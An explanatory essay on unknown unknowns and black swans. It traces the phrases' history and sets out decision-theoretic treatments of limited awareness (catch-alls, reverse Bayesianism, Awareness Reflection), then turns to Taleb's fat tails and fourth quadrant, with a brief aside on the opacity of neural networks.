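# Unknown unknowns, black swans and the unforeseen failures of opaque AI systems

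## What are unknown unknowns and black swans?

An unknown unknown is a gap in knowledge that a person is unaware of and so does not consider when making decisions. A black swan is an event of extreme impact that observers had not considered possible but afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. The term "unknown unknown" developed among American aerospace engineers by the 1960s. "Black swan" is an old figure of speech that Nassim Taleb (2007) gave its present meaning in *Prologue to The Black Swan*. Both terms have spread to finance, intelligence work and project management, and more recently to research on artificial intelligence (AI), where developers cannot fully explain how their systems behave and encounter failures that nobody had thought to test for.

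A known unknown, unlike an unknown unknown, is a gap in knowledge that a person is aware of. In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld gives the extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme as an example. American officials knew that they did not know it and could try to find out. His example of an unknown unknown is the plan to fly hijacked airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001.

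Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde make these definitions more exact in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A person can lack knowledge of something by having no belief about it, a false belief, or a true belief without decent grounds. How good a belief must be to count as knowledge depends on what is at stake. A watch that runs three minutes slow is good enough for most purposes, but not for working out how long is left to escape a bomb. Faulkner and his colleagues also base the distinction between known and unknown unknowns on what a person has in mind when deciding, because people can know about a gap in their knowledge and still not think of it then. A forgotten gap influences a decision no more than an undiscovered one, so it is simplest to count both as unknown unknowns.

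### Where the phrase comes from

In the 1960s the Pentagon pressed contractors to agree prices for weapons that they had yet to develop. An official history from the OSD Historical Office, which serves the US secretary of defence, describes a 1968 study for the aerospace industry's trade association in which Hudson Drake, of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, distinguished two kinds of technical problem. Contractors could foresee some problems, expected to solve them and could estimate their cost fairly precisely. They could not put a price on the others, which Drake called "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, steel brakes turned out to be inadequate and engineers had to develop new ones from beryllium. Drake added that an error in one estimate tended to grow as a project went on. The same history describes an earlier case in which Convair had already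 tooled up to build the F-102 interceptor when it became clear that drag was holding the aircraft below the speed of sound. The redesign forced the company to throw away 20,000 of its 30,000 tools.

Also in 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker used the modern pair of terms, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", for the technical problems of weapons development. In *unknown unknowns*, a post to a mailing list about American English, Lighter (2011) found the phrase in a 1969 Senate hearing, again in connection with fixed prices. By then, people in the trade had shortened it to "unk-unk". A few years later, Gilbert Fitzhugh, the chairman of a presidential panel on defence, explained unk-unks to senators and told them that "one cannot place a price on an unknown". Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) quotes his testimony. According to the dictionary entry in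 A Way with Words' *unk-unk*, the word spread from aerospace to the armed forces, government and business.

The phrase may be older than these documented uses. Faulkner and his co-authors, citing a 1992 work by Wideman, say engineers used the distinction in the 1950s. Lighter also found an apparent use in a 1950 social work journal but could not confirm it.

Some popular accounts trace the idea, on poor evidence, to the Johari window, a grid that the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised in 1955. The grid sorts facts about a person's behaviour and motives by whether the person knows them and whether other people do. One of its four cells holds facts that nobody knows, which sounds similar. But the grid compares what a person and others know about that person, while the engineers' distinction concerns whether people are aware of their own ignorance. Rumsfeld does not mention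 the window when he explains where he came across the idea. If the 1950 sentence is genuine, the phrase is also five years older than the grid.

Contractors had a reason to like the phrase "unknown unknowns", since it is hard to blame a firm for failing to budget for a problem that nobody could have foreseen. But an overrun caused by an optimistic bid can look much like one caused by an unknown unknown to people outside the project. The estimated cost of the Mark II, a set of navigation and attack electronics for the F-111 aircraft, rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. William George, who analysed the overrun for the Pentagon's comptroller, did not find the major unexpected problems that usually help to explain such an increase. According to the OSD Historical Office, he concluded that the Air Force and the contractor had both been unrealistic about the cost,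 and he suspected that the contractor knew what it was getting into.

Rumsfeld made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a briefing on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no direct link. Rumsfeld replied that reports that something hadn't happened always interested him. He then listed the known knowns, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and said that the last group tended to be the difficult one. A reporter asked whether Iraq was an unknown unknown, and he would not say. Another pointed out that the question had been whether he knew of any evidence, not about something unknowable.

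That objection was fair. By Rumsfeld's own definitions, a link that a reporter has just described aloud is at most a known unknown. He needed the simpler point that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which he also made a few minutes later. His memoir suggests that he had connected the two ideas for some time. He had heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both men sat on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers who had no information about an activity were inferring that it was not happening. Rumsfeld's remark at the briefing won him a British award for the most baffling remark by a public figure, but the distinction itself is clear.

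### From a bird to an event

The term "black swan" has a longer history. About 1,900 years ago the Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird as rare on earth as a black swan. Every swan his readers had seen was white, so he meant a bird that did not exist. Londoners in the sixteenth century still used the expression to mean something impossible. In 1697 a Dutch expedition led by Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia.

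The discovery of black swans gave philosophers a good example of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring a general rule from observed cases. Seeing only white swans, however many, does not prove that all swans are white, and a single black one shows that they are not. John Stuart Mill used swans to make this point in the nineteenth century, and Taleb opens his book with them. He uses the capitalized term "Black Swan" for an event that meets three conditions: it "lies outside the realm of regular expectations", it "carries an extreme impact", and people "concoct explanations for its occurrence after the fact". The discovery of the bird does not meet the second condition, because it mattered to hardly anyone except ornithologists. Taleb's examples include the outbreak of war in 1914 and the spread of the Internet, so the impact can be welcome.

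The third condition describes what people do after the event, so nobody can identify a black swan in advance. Under the first condition, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 2001, for example, did not surprise the men who planned them. Taleb calls a rare, high-impact event a grey swan if a suitable statistical model allows for it, such as a great earthquake in a region with a long record of smaller ones.

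### Six places for a possibility

The phrase "regular expectations" is vague. An event outside them could be one that people thought unlikely, one that they had dismissed as impossible, or one that they had never imagined. To distinguish these cases, Faulkner and colleagues start with the candidate answers to an open question, which they call hypothetical values. If the question is where the ball will land on a roulette wheel, the values are the numbers on the pockets. A person may or may not have imagined a given value. If she has, she may consider it possible, meaning that she can think of no insurmountable barrier to it, or she may rule it out. Whether the value is in fact possible does not depend on her beliefs.

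That makes six combinations. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has a 00. The 00 can belong to any of the six combinations, depending on the wheel and on what the player believes.

| The player's view of 00 | American wheel: 00 is possible | European wheel: 00 is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined and regarded as possible | 1. She knows that the wheel is American | 2. She takes the wheel for an American one |
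| Imagined and regarded as impossible | 3. She takes the wheel for a European one | 4. She knows that the wheel is European |
| Not imagined | 5. She has never heard of 00 | 6. She has never heard of 00, and it cannot come up |

The top row is her space of possibilities, the outcomes she has thought of and regards as possible. Conventional decision theory deals with these outcomes, as does the distinction economists usually draw between risk, which comes with definite probabilities, and uncertainty, which does not.

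Suppose a roulette player who has only ever seen European wheels unknowingly sits down at an American one. She thinks there are only 37 possible outcomes, and she puts one chip on every number from 0 to 36. A winning number returns 36 chips including the stake, so she expects to lose exactly one chip whatever happens. If the ball lands on 00, which only the American wheel has, she loses all 37.

The chance of that is 1 in 38 on any spin, and the chance that 00 comes up at least once in a hundred spins is about 93%. Her calculation fails because 00 is missing from her list, which is different from being listed with a low probability. Over that many spins, 00 is not even rare. Taleb is not quite consistent about the role of rarity. He calls the first of his three conditions "rarity" when he sums them up, but in a later passage that Faulkner and colleagues quote, he insists that being rare is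 not enough and that the event has to be unexpected.

Now take a second player, who knows both kinds of wheel and is sure that this one is European, so she has considered 00 and ruled it out. Her loss is the same as the first player's, but it comes from a false belief about this wheel rather than from not knowing that 00 exists. If someone points out the extra pocket, 00 moves into cell 1 for both women.

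Faulkner and colleagues place black swans in cells 3 and 5, which hold outcomes that are possible in fact but absent from the person's space of possibilities. (The event must also have an extreme impact and attract explanations afterwards.) A black swan may therefore be something that nobody had imagined, or something that people had imagined and wrongly ruled out. The bird itself belongs in cell 3, with the second player's 00, because Europeans had been talking about black swans since Juvenal but were certain that none existed. Someone who worries about errors like the second player's can review the possibilities already dismissed and ask how good the reasons were. This doesn't help with errors like the first player's, because the first player never considered the possibility at all.

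The next number is a known unknown for both players, since each knows that she does not know it. But neither is aware of her ignorance about the wheel. The first has no beliefs at all about wheels with a double zero, and the second has a false belief about the wheel in front of her. By the definitions above, each of these is an unknown unknown, and each leaves a possible answer out of a question that the player knew was open. Sometimes nobody has asked the question, and the space of possibilities is then empty, because people who are unaware of a gap in their knowledge cannot have considered what might fill it.

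The player cannot fill in the table before the event. She knows which outcomes she accepts and which she rejects, but she cannot tell cell 1 from cell 2, or cell 3 from cell 4, and she cannot write down any entry for the bottom row. Only a bystander who knows the wheel, or the player herself after the event, can do that. Roulette is an unusually easy case because the game is closed and simple enough for a bystander to know every outcome, whereas with a war or a new technology there may be no such bystander.

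### Neural networks and opacity

Anyone can check a roulette wheel's odds by counting its pockets, but there is no comparable check for a neural network, the kind of program behind most present-day AI. A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a large network has many billions of them. Engineers usually start with random parameter values and adjust them through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure feeds examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats these steps many times. Deep learning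 is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. It produces an opaque system, meaning one whose behaviour nobody, including its designers, can predict or explain by examining its parts. The designers can look up every parameter, but they can't work out from those numbers how the network will respond to an untried input without running it.

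## How can anyone reason about possibilities they have not thought of?

The economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). One of Knight's examples of risk was bottles bursting in a champagne cellar. A producer loses nearly the same share every year and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such record, because there are too few similar decisions to calculate a frequency. He has to rely on judgement, and Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for such cases.

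John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always rank one against another. Someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black may have no good reason to call rain more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely. In a 1937 article, Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention.

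But Knight's manufacturer and Keynes's investor can both say what they are uncertain about. The price of copper will be some number, and there will be a war or there won't. They can list the possible answers but can't give each one a probability, so these are known unknowns. The new invention comes closest to being an exception, since a person who asks how long it will stay in use can rarely name what will replace it. But she can still list the possible answers in years.

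### Decisions with a complete list

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also starts from a list. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a decision based on events in Australia in the 1920s: whether to release a moth that might destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Suppose a conservationist thinks that the moth will either live on the cactus and kill it or die out. She gives these states of the world probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She also gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. (The numbers here are invented.)

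| | Moth lives on the cactus (0.6) | Moth dies out (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus gone: 100 | Cactus thrives, money wasted: −10 | 56 |
| Keep digging by hand | Cactus thrives: 0 | Cactus thrives: 0 | 0 |

To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies each utility in its row by the probability of its column and adds the results. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) = 56, so she releases it.

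She has not considered that the moth might live on native plants instead and become a pest itself. The real moth worked as hoped, but other species that Australians introduced to control pests did not. Her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 already add up to 1, so her arithmetic does not show that a column is missing.

The theory has become more subjective over time. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and showed how to work out a person's utilities from her choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) Leonard Savage showed how to work out both her probabilities and her utilities from her choices, provided that these were consistent (if she prefers A to B and B to C, for example, she must prefer A to C). The theorist still had to supply the list of states.

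Savage knew this. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who followed the first to its limit would have to choose a single plan for her whole life, considering everything that might happen. Savage thought this ridiculous and said nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He therefore restricted his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions of a situation that ignore most distinctions between states. He had no complete rules for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. The conservationist made her mistake in choosing her small world, before the theory applies.

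Steele and Stefánsson use the term limited awareness for being unaware of some relevant possibilities. By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore covers possibilities that have slipped her mind as well as those no scientist has yet conceived of, as the term unknown unknowns does.

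Awareness can grow in two ways. If the conservationist realizes that there may be a drought, she can split each of her columns into a dry and a wet version. Steele and Stefánsson call this refinement. If she realizes that the moth may live on native plants, she has to add a column that conflicts with both of the old ones. They call this expansion, and it causes more trouble for the theory because the old columns were supposed to cover everything.

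### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious fix is to add a third column headed "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony called such an entry a catch-all in 1970. The new column makes the list complete by definition, but the conservationist now needs a probability for it and a utility for each act in it.

Many philosophers think there is no sensible way to assign a probability to the catch-all, the possibility that the truth is not on one's list. Wesley Salmon wrote of this probability's "utter intractability". Scientists normally judge a theory by how well it fits the evidence, but nobody can check the fit of a theory that has not been formulated. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry.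 If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the book may well be something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories were later abandoned has reason to expect the same of today's theories. Listed possibilities can be just as hard to assess. Someone who has never discussed novels or poetry with the friend may have no idea which is more likely.

The reply shows that a catch-all can sometimes have a reasonable probability. In both examples, though, the person can draw on a relevant record, either of a friend's tastes or of what happened to earlier theories. The conservationist would need a similar record, such as a count of how often introduced species had caused a kind of trouble that nobody had predicted. De Canson accepts that some catch-alls are harder to assess than others, and the conservationist's would be hard to assess if there had been few such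 introductions.

The utilities are even harder. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, points out that analysts commonly avoid the problem by assuming that an unforeseen event would make every option equally good or bad. The catch-all then adds the same amount to every row, so analysts can ignore it. But this assumption is wrong for the moth, which can do no damage if it stays in its box.

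Bordley's own proposal is to estimate the utilities of unforeseen events from those of events the decision maker did foresee. The decision maker ranks the characteristics that matter to her, such as the number of native plants lost, by importance. For each kind of unforeseen event, she finds the foreseen events that match it on as many of the top characteristics as possible and uses their average utility. She doesn't need to say what the unforeseen event would be, only how probable it is that it would resemble each group of foreseen ones. For an event that resembles none of them, however, Bordley goes back to assuming that all options are equally good. The method therefore works best for mild surprises and leaves out the strangest ones, which may matter most.

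Steele and Stefánsson object to the catch-all on different grounds. If it means every possibility a person has left out, she needs some idea of the complete set so that she can subtract her own list from it, and it is hard to see how she could have one. The catch-all also misdescribes people who don't suspect they have left anything out, such as the roulette player who had never heard of a double zero. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to build a person's possibilities from the basic propositions she has in mind, so that the set grows when she thinks of something new.

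Computer scientists and economists have developed models of unawareness since the 1980s. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information. A person who has never heard of droughts, for example, cannot consider whether one is coming. In the models of Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper, people with different awareness reason in different state spaces. Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in a poorer space. For example, "the moth lives on the cactus, and there is a drought" corresponds to "the moth lives on the cactus". A modeller can then describe a negotiation or a game in which one player has thought of something that another has not.

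De Canson (2024) argues in *On Algebra Relativisation* that making the set of propositions depend on what a person is aware of leads to "insurmountable difficulties". De Canson would make it depend instead on the person's "subjective modality" (modality is the philosophers' word for what is possible or necessary). In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the orthodox view that the full space never changes and all awareness growth is refinement, even when it looks like expansion. On this view, the conservationist who thinks of native plants has split "something else" into "the moth lives on native plants" and a smaller "something else".

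The dispute matters most for people who don't suspect they have missed any possibilities, because the two sides describe these people's state of mind differently. For people who do suspect a gap, Steele and Stefánsson also use a catch-all, which they call subjective. It stands for whatever the person thinks she may have missed, rather than everything she has actually missed. On either account, she still has to assign numbers to the catch-all.

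### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose that a colleague now mentions the native plants. What should happen to the old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4?

Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, has a rule for ordinary learning called conditionalization. When a person learns that A is true, her new probability for B should be her old probability for B given A, written P(B | A). She deletes the possibilities that conflict with A and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add to 1. The rule doesn't help the conservationist, because she has gained a possibility and eliminated none.

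The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that she should run the procedure backwards, which they called reverse Bayesianism. She scales the old probabilities down to make room for the new one and keeps their proportions. If P is her probability before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and have positive probability,

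P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose she gives the native plants a probability of 0.1. That leaves 0.9 for the old columns, which become 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, still in the ratio 1.5 to 1. If a plague of moths on native plants has a utility of −800, the expected utility of releasing the moth falls from 56 to 54 − 3.6 − 80 = −29.6, and she should leave it in the box.

The rule seems sensible here, since the colleague's remark gives no evidence about whether the moth is more likely to thrive on cactus than to die out. But the decision depends on the 0.1, which reverse Bayesianism does not supply. With these utilities, any probability above about 0.065 for the native plants would reverse her choice.

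People often become aware of a possibility and learn a fact about it at the same moment. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient whose symptoms could come from disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor phones to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. Piermont has the patient extend the old probabilities to cover the new distinction, perhaps giving each variant 1/8, and then conditionalize in the usual way. The results are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, because the news was only about C, but C is now less probable relative to both. Piermont also shows that if the new evidence cuts across every possibility the patient had previously distinguished, the old probabilities can change in almost any way, except that anything with probability zero must stay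 at zero.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios can change even when the person learns no new fact. In one of their examples, a man's partner tells him she will be working late, but that evening he sees her go into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. He also considers that they might be warm friends or mere acquaintances, but thinks both much less likely. Another friend then points out that his birthday is coming up and that the two may have met to plan a surprise party. He had not thought of that, and he now has much less reason to prefer the affair to the warm friendship.

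Suppose he had thought an affair eight times as probable as a warm friendship. Reverse Bayesianism requires that ratio to stay the same, however likely he now thinks the party is. That can't be right, because the lie about working late had seemed to point to an affair, and a surprise party explains it just as well. Planning one together is also something warm friends do.

A defender of the rule could say that the man's awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and that he then learns something else that changes them. Piermont's patient does go through both steps, because the doctor reports a test result. But the friend who mentions the party only raises a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson reasonably object that nothing would cause the second step in this case, and that defenders would be adding it only to save the rule.

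Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, also argues against reverse Bayesianism. In one of Mahtani's examples, quoted by Steele and Stefánsson, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and lion each have a probability of 0.5 for you. Then you realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The coin is still fair, so heads and tails should remain equally probable. But heads and lion also had equal probabilities and exclude each other, so reverse Bayesianism requires them to remain equal too. Tails and lion must then have the same probability, which leaves a probability of zero for Stonehenge, the possibility you have just discovered.

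Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs should survive awareness growth unchanged. The old ratios hold when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, as with the moth. The person can judge whether it is relevant only once she knows what it is.

### Preparing for a surprise

A policy-maker can prepare for awareness growth, the discovery of possibilities she had not considered. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried the technique on anything close to the scale needed to offset climate change, and its advocates admit that they do not know most of the side effects. A policy-maker can be fairly confident that a global programme would reveal consequences that nobody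 can yet describe.

Suppose she prefers spraying to not spraying under every outcome she can list. She may still decide against it, without giving up expected utility theory or adopting a separate precautionary principle, because the catch-all belongs in the calculation too. For example, the listed outcomes might have a total probability of 0.9 and make spraying 10 units better on average, leaving a probability of 0.1 for the catch-all. Spraying and not spraying then have equal expected utility if spraying is on average 90 units worse under the unforeseen outcomes, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. If she refuses to spray, and her choices are otherwise consistent, an observer can infer that she expects spraying to be more than 90 units worse under those outcomes.

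The comparison has to cover both options, as not spraying could also bring surprises. The inference also requires her to regard some outcomes as fully described. For instance, she might know that spraying could cause severe smog, and distinguish smog with no other effects from smog with further effects that she can't specify. Her preferences in the two cases would then show how much she fears the further effects. But if she suspects that every outcome on her list has consequences she can't specify, she has no baseline.

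Steele and Stefánsson regard this kind of reasoning as ordinary. People go to film festivals partly to discover genres they have never heard of, and they can compare that with an evening at home. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø suggest that the value a person puts on a catch-all reflects how much she likes surprises in general. Steele and Stefánsson think she can also use what she knows about the subject. For example, a policy-maker may expect bad surprises from spraying because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems.

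They also propose a rule, Awareness Reflection, for anyone who expects her awareness to grow. If a person predicts that the only change between now and some later time will be that she becomes more aware, her present probability for any proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have each one. The idea is that she will be just as rational and well informed later as she is now, and will have thought of more possibilities. If she expects to become less confident of sunshine, she should be less confident today. The rule does not apply if she expects something else, such as a mind-altering drug, to interfere with her judgement.

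Suppose she gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and leaves 0.2 for some kind of weather she hasn't thought of, which is in fact mist. She expects that once she thinks of it, she will give sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2, or the reverse, with equal probability. The average for each is 0.4, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. Yet she is certain that she will become three times as confident of one as of the other, although she is now equally confident of both. She is therefore planning to violate reverse Bayesianism, and Steele and Stefánsson see nothing irrational in that.

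Their formal argument for the rule is a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts because each looks fair, but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her probability for sun will be exactly 0.4 once her awareness has grown. Awareness Reflection then requires her present probability for sun, given that this happens, to be 0.4 as well, but hers is 0.6. A bookmaker sells her three tickets for a total of 70 cents, at prices that match her present probabilities. If her probability for sun becomes 0.4, he buys a fourth ticket from her at the price she then thinks fair. The table shows her gains and losses in cents.

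| | Later probability is not 0.4 | It is 0.4, and the sun shines | It is 0.4, and there is no sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Ticket for 30 cents: pays $1 if her probability is 0.4 and the sun shines | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Ticket for 30 cents: pays 60 cents if her probability is not 0.4 | +60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket for 10 cents: pays 20 cents if her probability is 0.4 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
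| Ticket she later sells for 40 cents: she pays $1 if the sun shines | no sale | −60 | +40 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

She loses 10 cents whatever happens. The argument requires her to have definite expectations about how what she becomes aware of will affect her present beliefs, though she need not know what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people may not have such expectations. For those cases they fall back on a weaker rule that forbids a mismatch only where the relevant probabilities exist.

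Bordley had earlier raised a more basic doubt about such arguments, which assume that a person will take any bet at a price that matches her probabilities. Suppose someone offers the conservationist a ticket that pays $1 if the moth lives on the cactus, for 60 cents, or one that pays $1 if it dies out, for 40 cents. Both prices may seem fair if these are the only two possibilities, as on her original list. But if she suspects that something else may happen, she can reasonably refuse both tickets, because either might then be worthless or leave her worse off in a way she can't foresee. If she refuses to bet, she can't fall victim to a Dutch book. People often refuse a bet that looks too good because they suspect a catch.

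Giving the catch-all its own probability deals with part of this. If she assigns 0.1 to "something else", the tickets are worth 54 and 36 cents to her, and she has an ordinary reason to turn them down at 60 and 40 cents. This does not deal with her worry about what holding a ticket would mean if the unforeseen event occurred. Steele and Stefánsson assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in every case, including the one she can't describe. That assumption hardly matters for a small bet on the weather, but it is much less safe for a decision about the stratosphere, where the case depends mostly on the informal argument about deferring to a more aware self.

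Awareness Reflection only tests whether her present and expected future beliefs fit together, so she cannot use it to work out how probable a surprise is. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that if she has repeatedly become aware of possibilities she had overlooked, she has inductive evidence that she is overlooking others now. Schipper finds the argument compelling. Steele and Stefánsson add that she should look at where the past surprises occurred. If most came in decisions that were new to her or unusually complex, she should expect more surprises in decisions of that kind.

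Schipper shows how to make such expectations more exact. A naturalist collecting insects on an unexplored island can't give a probability to any particular unknown species, but she can give one to the next insect belonging to a species she has not yet caught, or to the third and fifth belonging to the same species. Statisticians have formulas for these probabilities, and Schipper works out what pattern of choices would show that a person's beliefs follow them. The best-known formulas also obey reverse Bayesianism, which makes sense because finding a new species is no evidence about which of two familiar ones is more common.

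The naturalist can sample the same island repeatedly, but the conservationist may release only one moth, and she has to decide which earlier cases resemble hers. A record without surprises can also mislead. The roulette player's experience of European wheels would not have prepared her for the American one. Even a reliable count of past surprises shows only how often they happen. The conservationist's decision depended just as much on the −800, which she could not have put in her table before her colleague mentioned the native plants.

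## What does Taleb claim, and how well does the argument hold?

Taleb's best-known example of a misleading record is a turkey. As Taleb tells it in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), people feed the bird for 1,000 days, and every meal adds to its evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 they kill it. The turkey is most confident the evening before, when it has the most data. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the feeding was preparing it for slaughter. Taleb was thinking of finance. A friend of his had bought a package of risky mortgage loans, partly with borrowed money, because thirty years of history supposedly showed that the trade was safe.

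Taleb describes two habits of thought that make such mistakes more likely. One is the narrative fallacy, which is fitting a persuasive story to past events and mistaking it for understanding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, economists had several explanations for why the economy had become calmer, and these made it look as if the calm would last. The same habit produces the after-the-fact explanations that are part of Taleb's definition of a black swan.

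The ludic fallacy, from the Latin for "game", is the belief that life resembles a game with known rules and odds. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of treating shares in a drug company as lottery tickets. A lottery player can look up the prize and the chance of winning it, but nobody can tell an investor how likely the company is to discover a blockbuster drug, or how much the drug would earn. An investor who uses a model to calculate a 0.01% chance of disaster has not allowed for the risk that the model is wrong.

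### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb divides random quantities between two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, no single observation can change the total much. If the heaviest person on earth joins a group of 1,000 people, their total weight hardly rises. In Extremistan, one observation can exceed all the others combined, as Bill Gates's wealth would if he joined the same group. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme values dominate the total.

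In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) compares how extreme totals arise. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, both are probably about 2.05 metres tall, whereas if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has almost all of it.

The same contrast appears in the probabilities. In a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that a draw exceeds 3 is 0.00135. The chance that two independent draws both exceed 3 is the square of that, about 1.8 in a million. The chance that a single draw exceeds 6 is only about 1 in a billion, so two draws above 3 are about 1,800 times as likely as one above 6.

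A Pareto distribution behaves in the opposite way. If its minimum is 1, the chance that a draw X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α),

where a smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. An exponent of 1.16 gives the familiar pattern in which the top 20% of people own about 80% of the wealth. The chance of one draw above 20 is then 20^(−1.16), or about 3.1%. The chance of two draws above 10 is (10^(−1.16))², or about 0.5%. The single extreme draw is now more than six times as likely as the two smaller ones.

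Under the Pareto distribution, doubling x multiplies the probability of exceeding it by about 0.45, however large x is. Under the normal distribution, doubling x from 3 to 6 divides that probability by more than a million. This is why insurers can cope with many ordinary claims but, in Taleb's view, should not sell unlimited cover against catastrophes.

A fat-tailed quantity also has no typical extreme value. With a tail exponent of 1.16, draws above 10 average 72.5 and draws above 100 average 725. Draws above 4 from a standard normal distribution average about 4.2. Human lifespans resemble the normal case, since a woman of 79 can expect about ten more years and a woman of 90 fewer than five. War deaths resemble the fat-tailed case, so a correct prediction that a war will happen says little about how many people it will kill.

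The average of a fat-tailed quantity can be very hard to estimate. The Pareto distribution in the example has a mean of 7.25, but about 90% of draws fall below it, so most small samples give too low a figure. Taleb calculated how many observations would make the average as stable as 30 observations make it for a normal variable. A one-sided variable needs about 1.9 million if its exponent is 1.25 and about 190 trillion if its exponent is 1.125. The example's exponent of 1.16 lies between the two. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the sample average never settles. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, repeats Taleb's cautious rule that variables with an exponent of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice.

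Taleb has good evidence that financial prices have fat tails. Kurtosis, a common measure of how fat the tails are, raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power and adds up the results. In normal data covering several decades, the largest observation should supply about 0.8% of that sum. Taleb found that it supplied 79% for the S&P 500 share index over 56 years and 94% for silver over 46. According to Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, the largest S&P 500 observation was the crash of 1987.

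But the fourth power exaggerates the effect, so one day can dominate the kurtosis without dominating investors' total gains and losses. Many studies put the exponent for economic variables between 2 and 3 on average, and at those values the mean is far easier to estimate than in the Pareto example. Taleb objects that the exponent varies widely across variables. Even so, the figure of 190 trillion applies to variables like wealth or book sales and should not be applied to share prices.

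### The fourth quadrant

How much a fat tail matters depends on the decision. Some decisions depend only on whether something will happen, while others also depend on how large it will be. Taleb maps these two types of decision against his two countries. The examples here are not Taleb's.

| | Mediocristan | Extremistan |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes or no matters | First quadrant: a bet on a coin toss | Second quadrant: a bet of a fixed sum on whether a novel will sell a million copies |
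| Size matters too | Third quadrant: the total weight of passengers on a ferry | Fourth quadrant: a bank's losses in a crash |

Taleb thinks that statistics works very well in the first quadrant and surprisingly well in the third. Researchers understand the problems in the second, but few real decisions fall there. In the fourth, he thinks people should not rely on statistical estimates. They can instead change the decision, for example by capping the payout on each insurance claim, so that the loss behaves more like one in the third quadrant.

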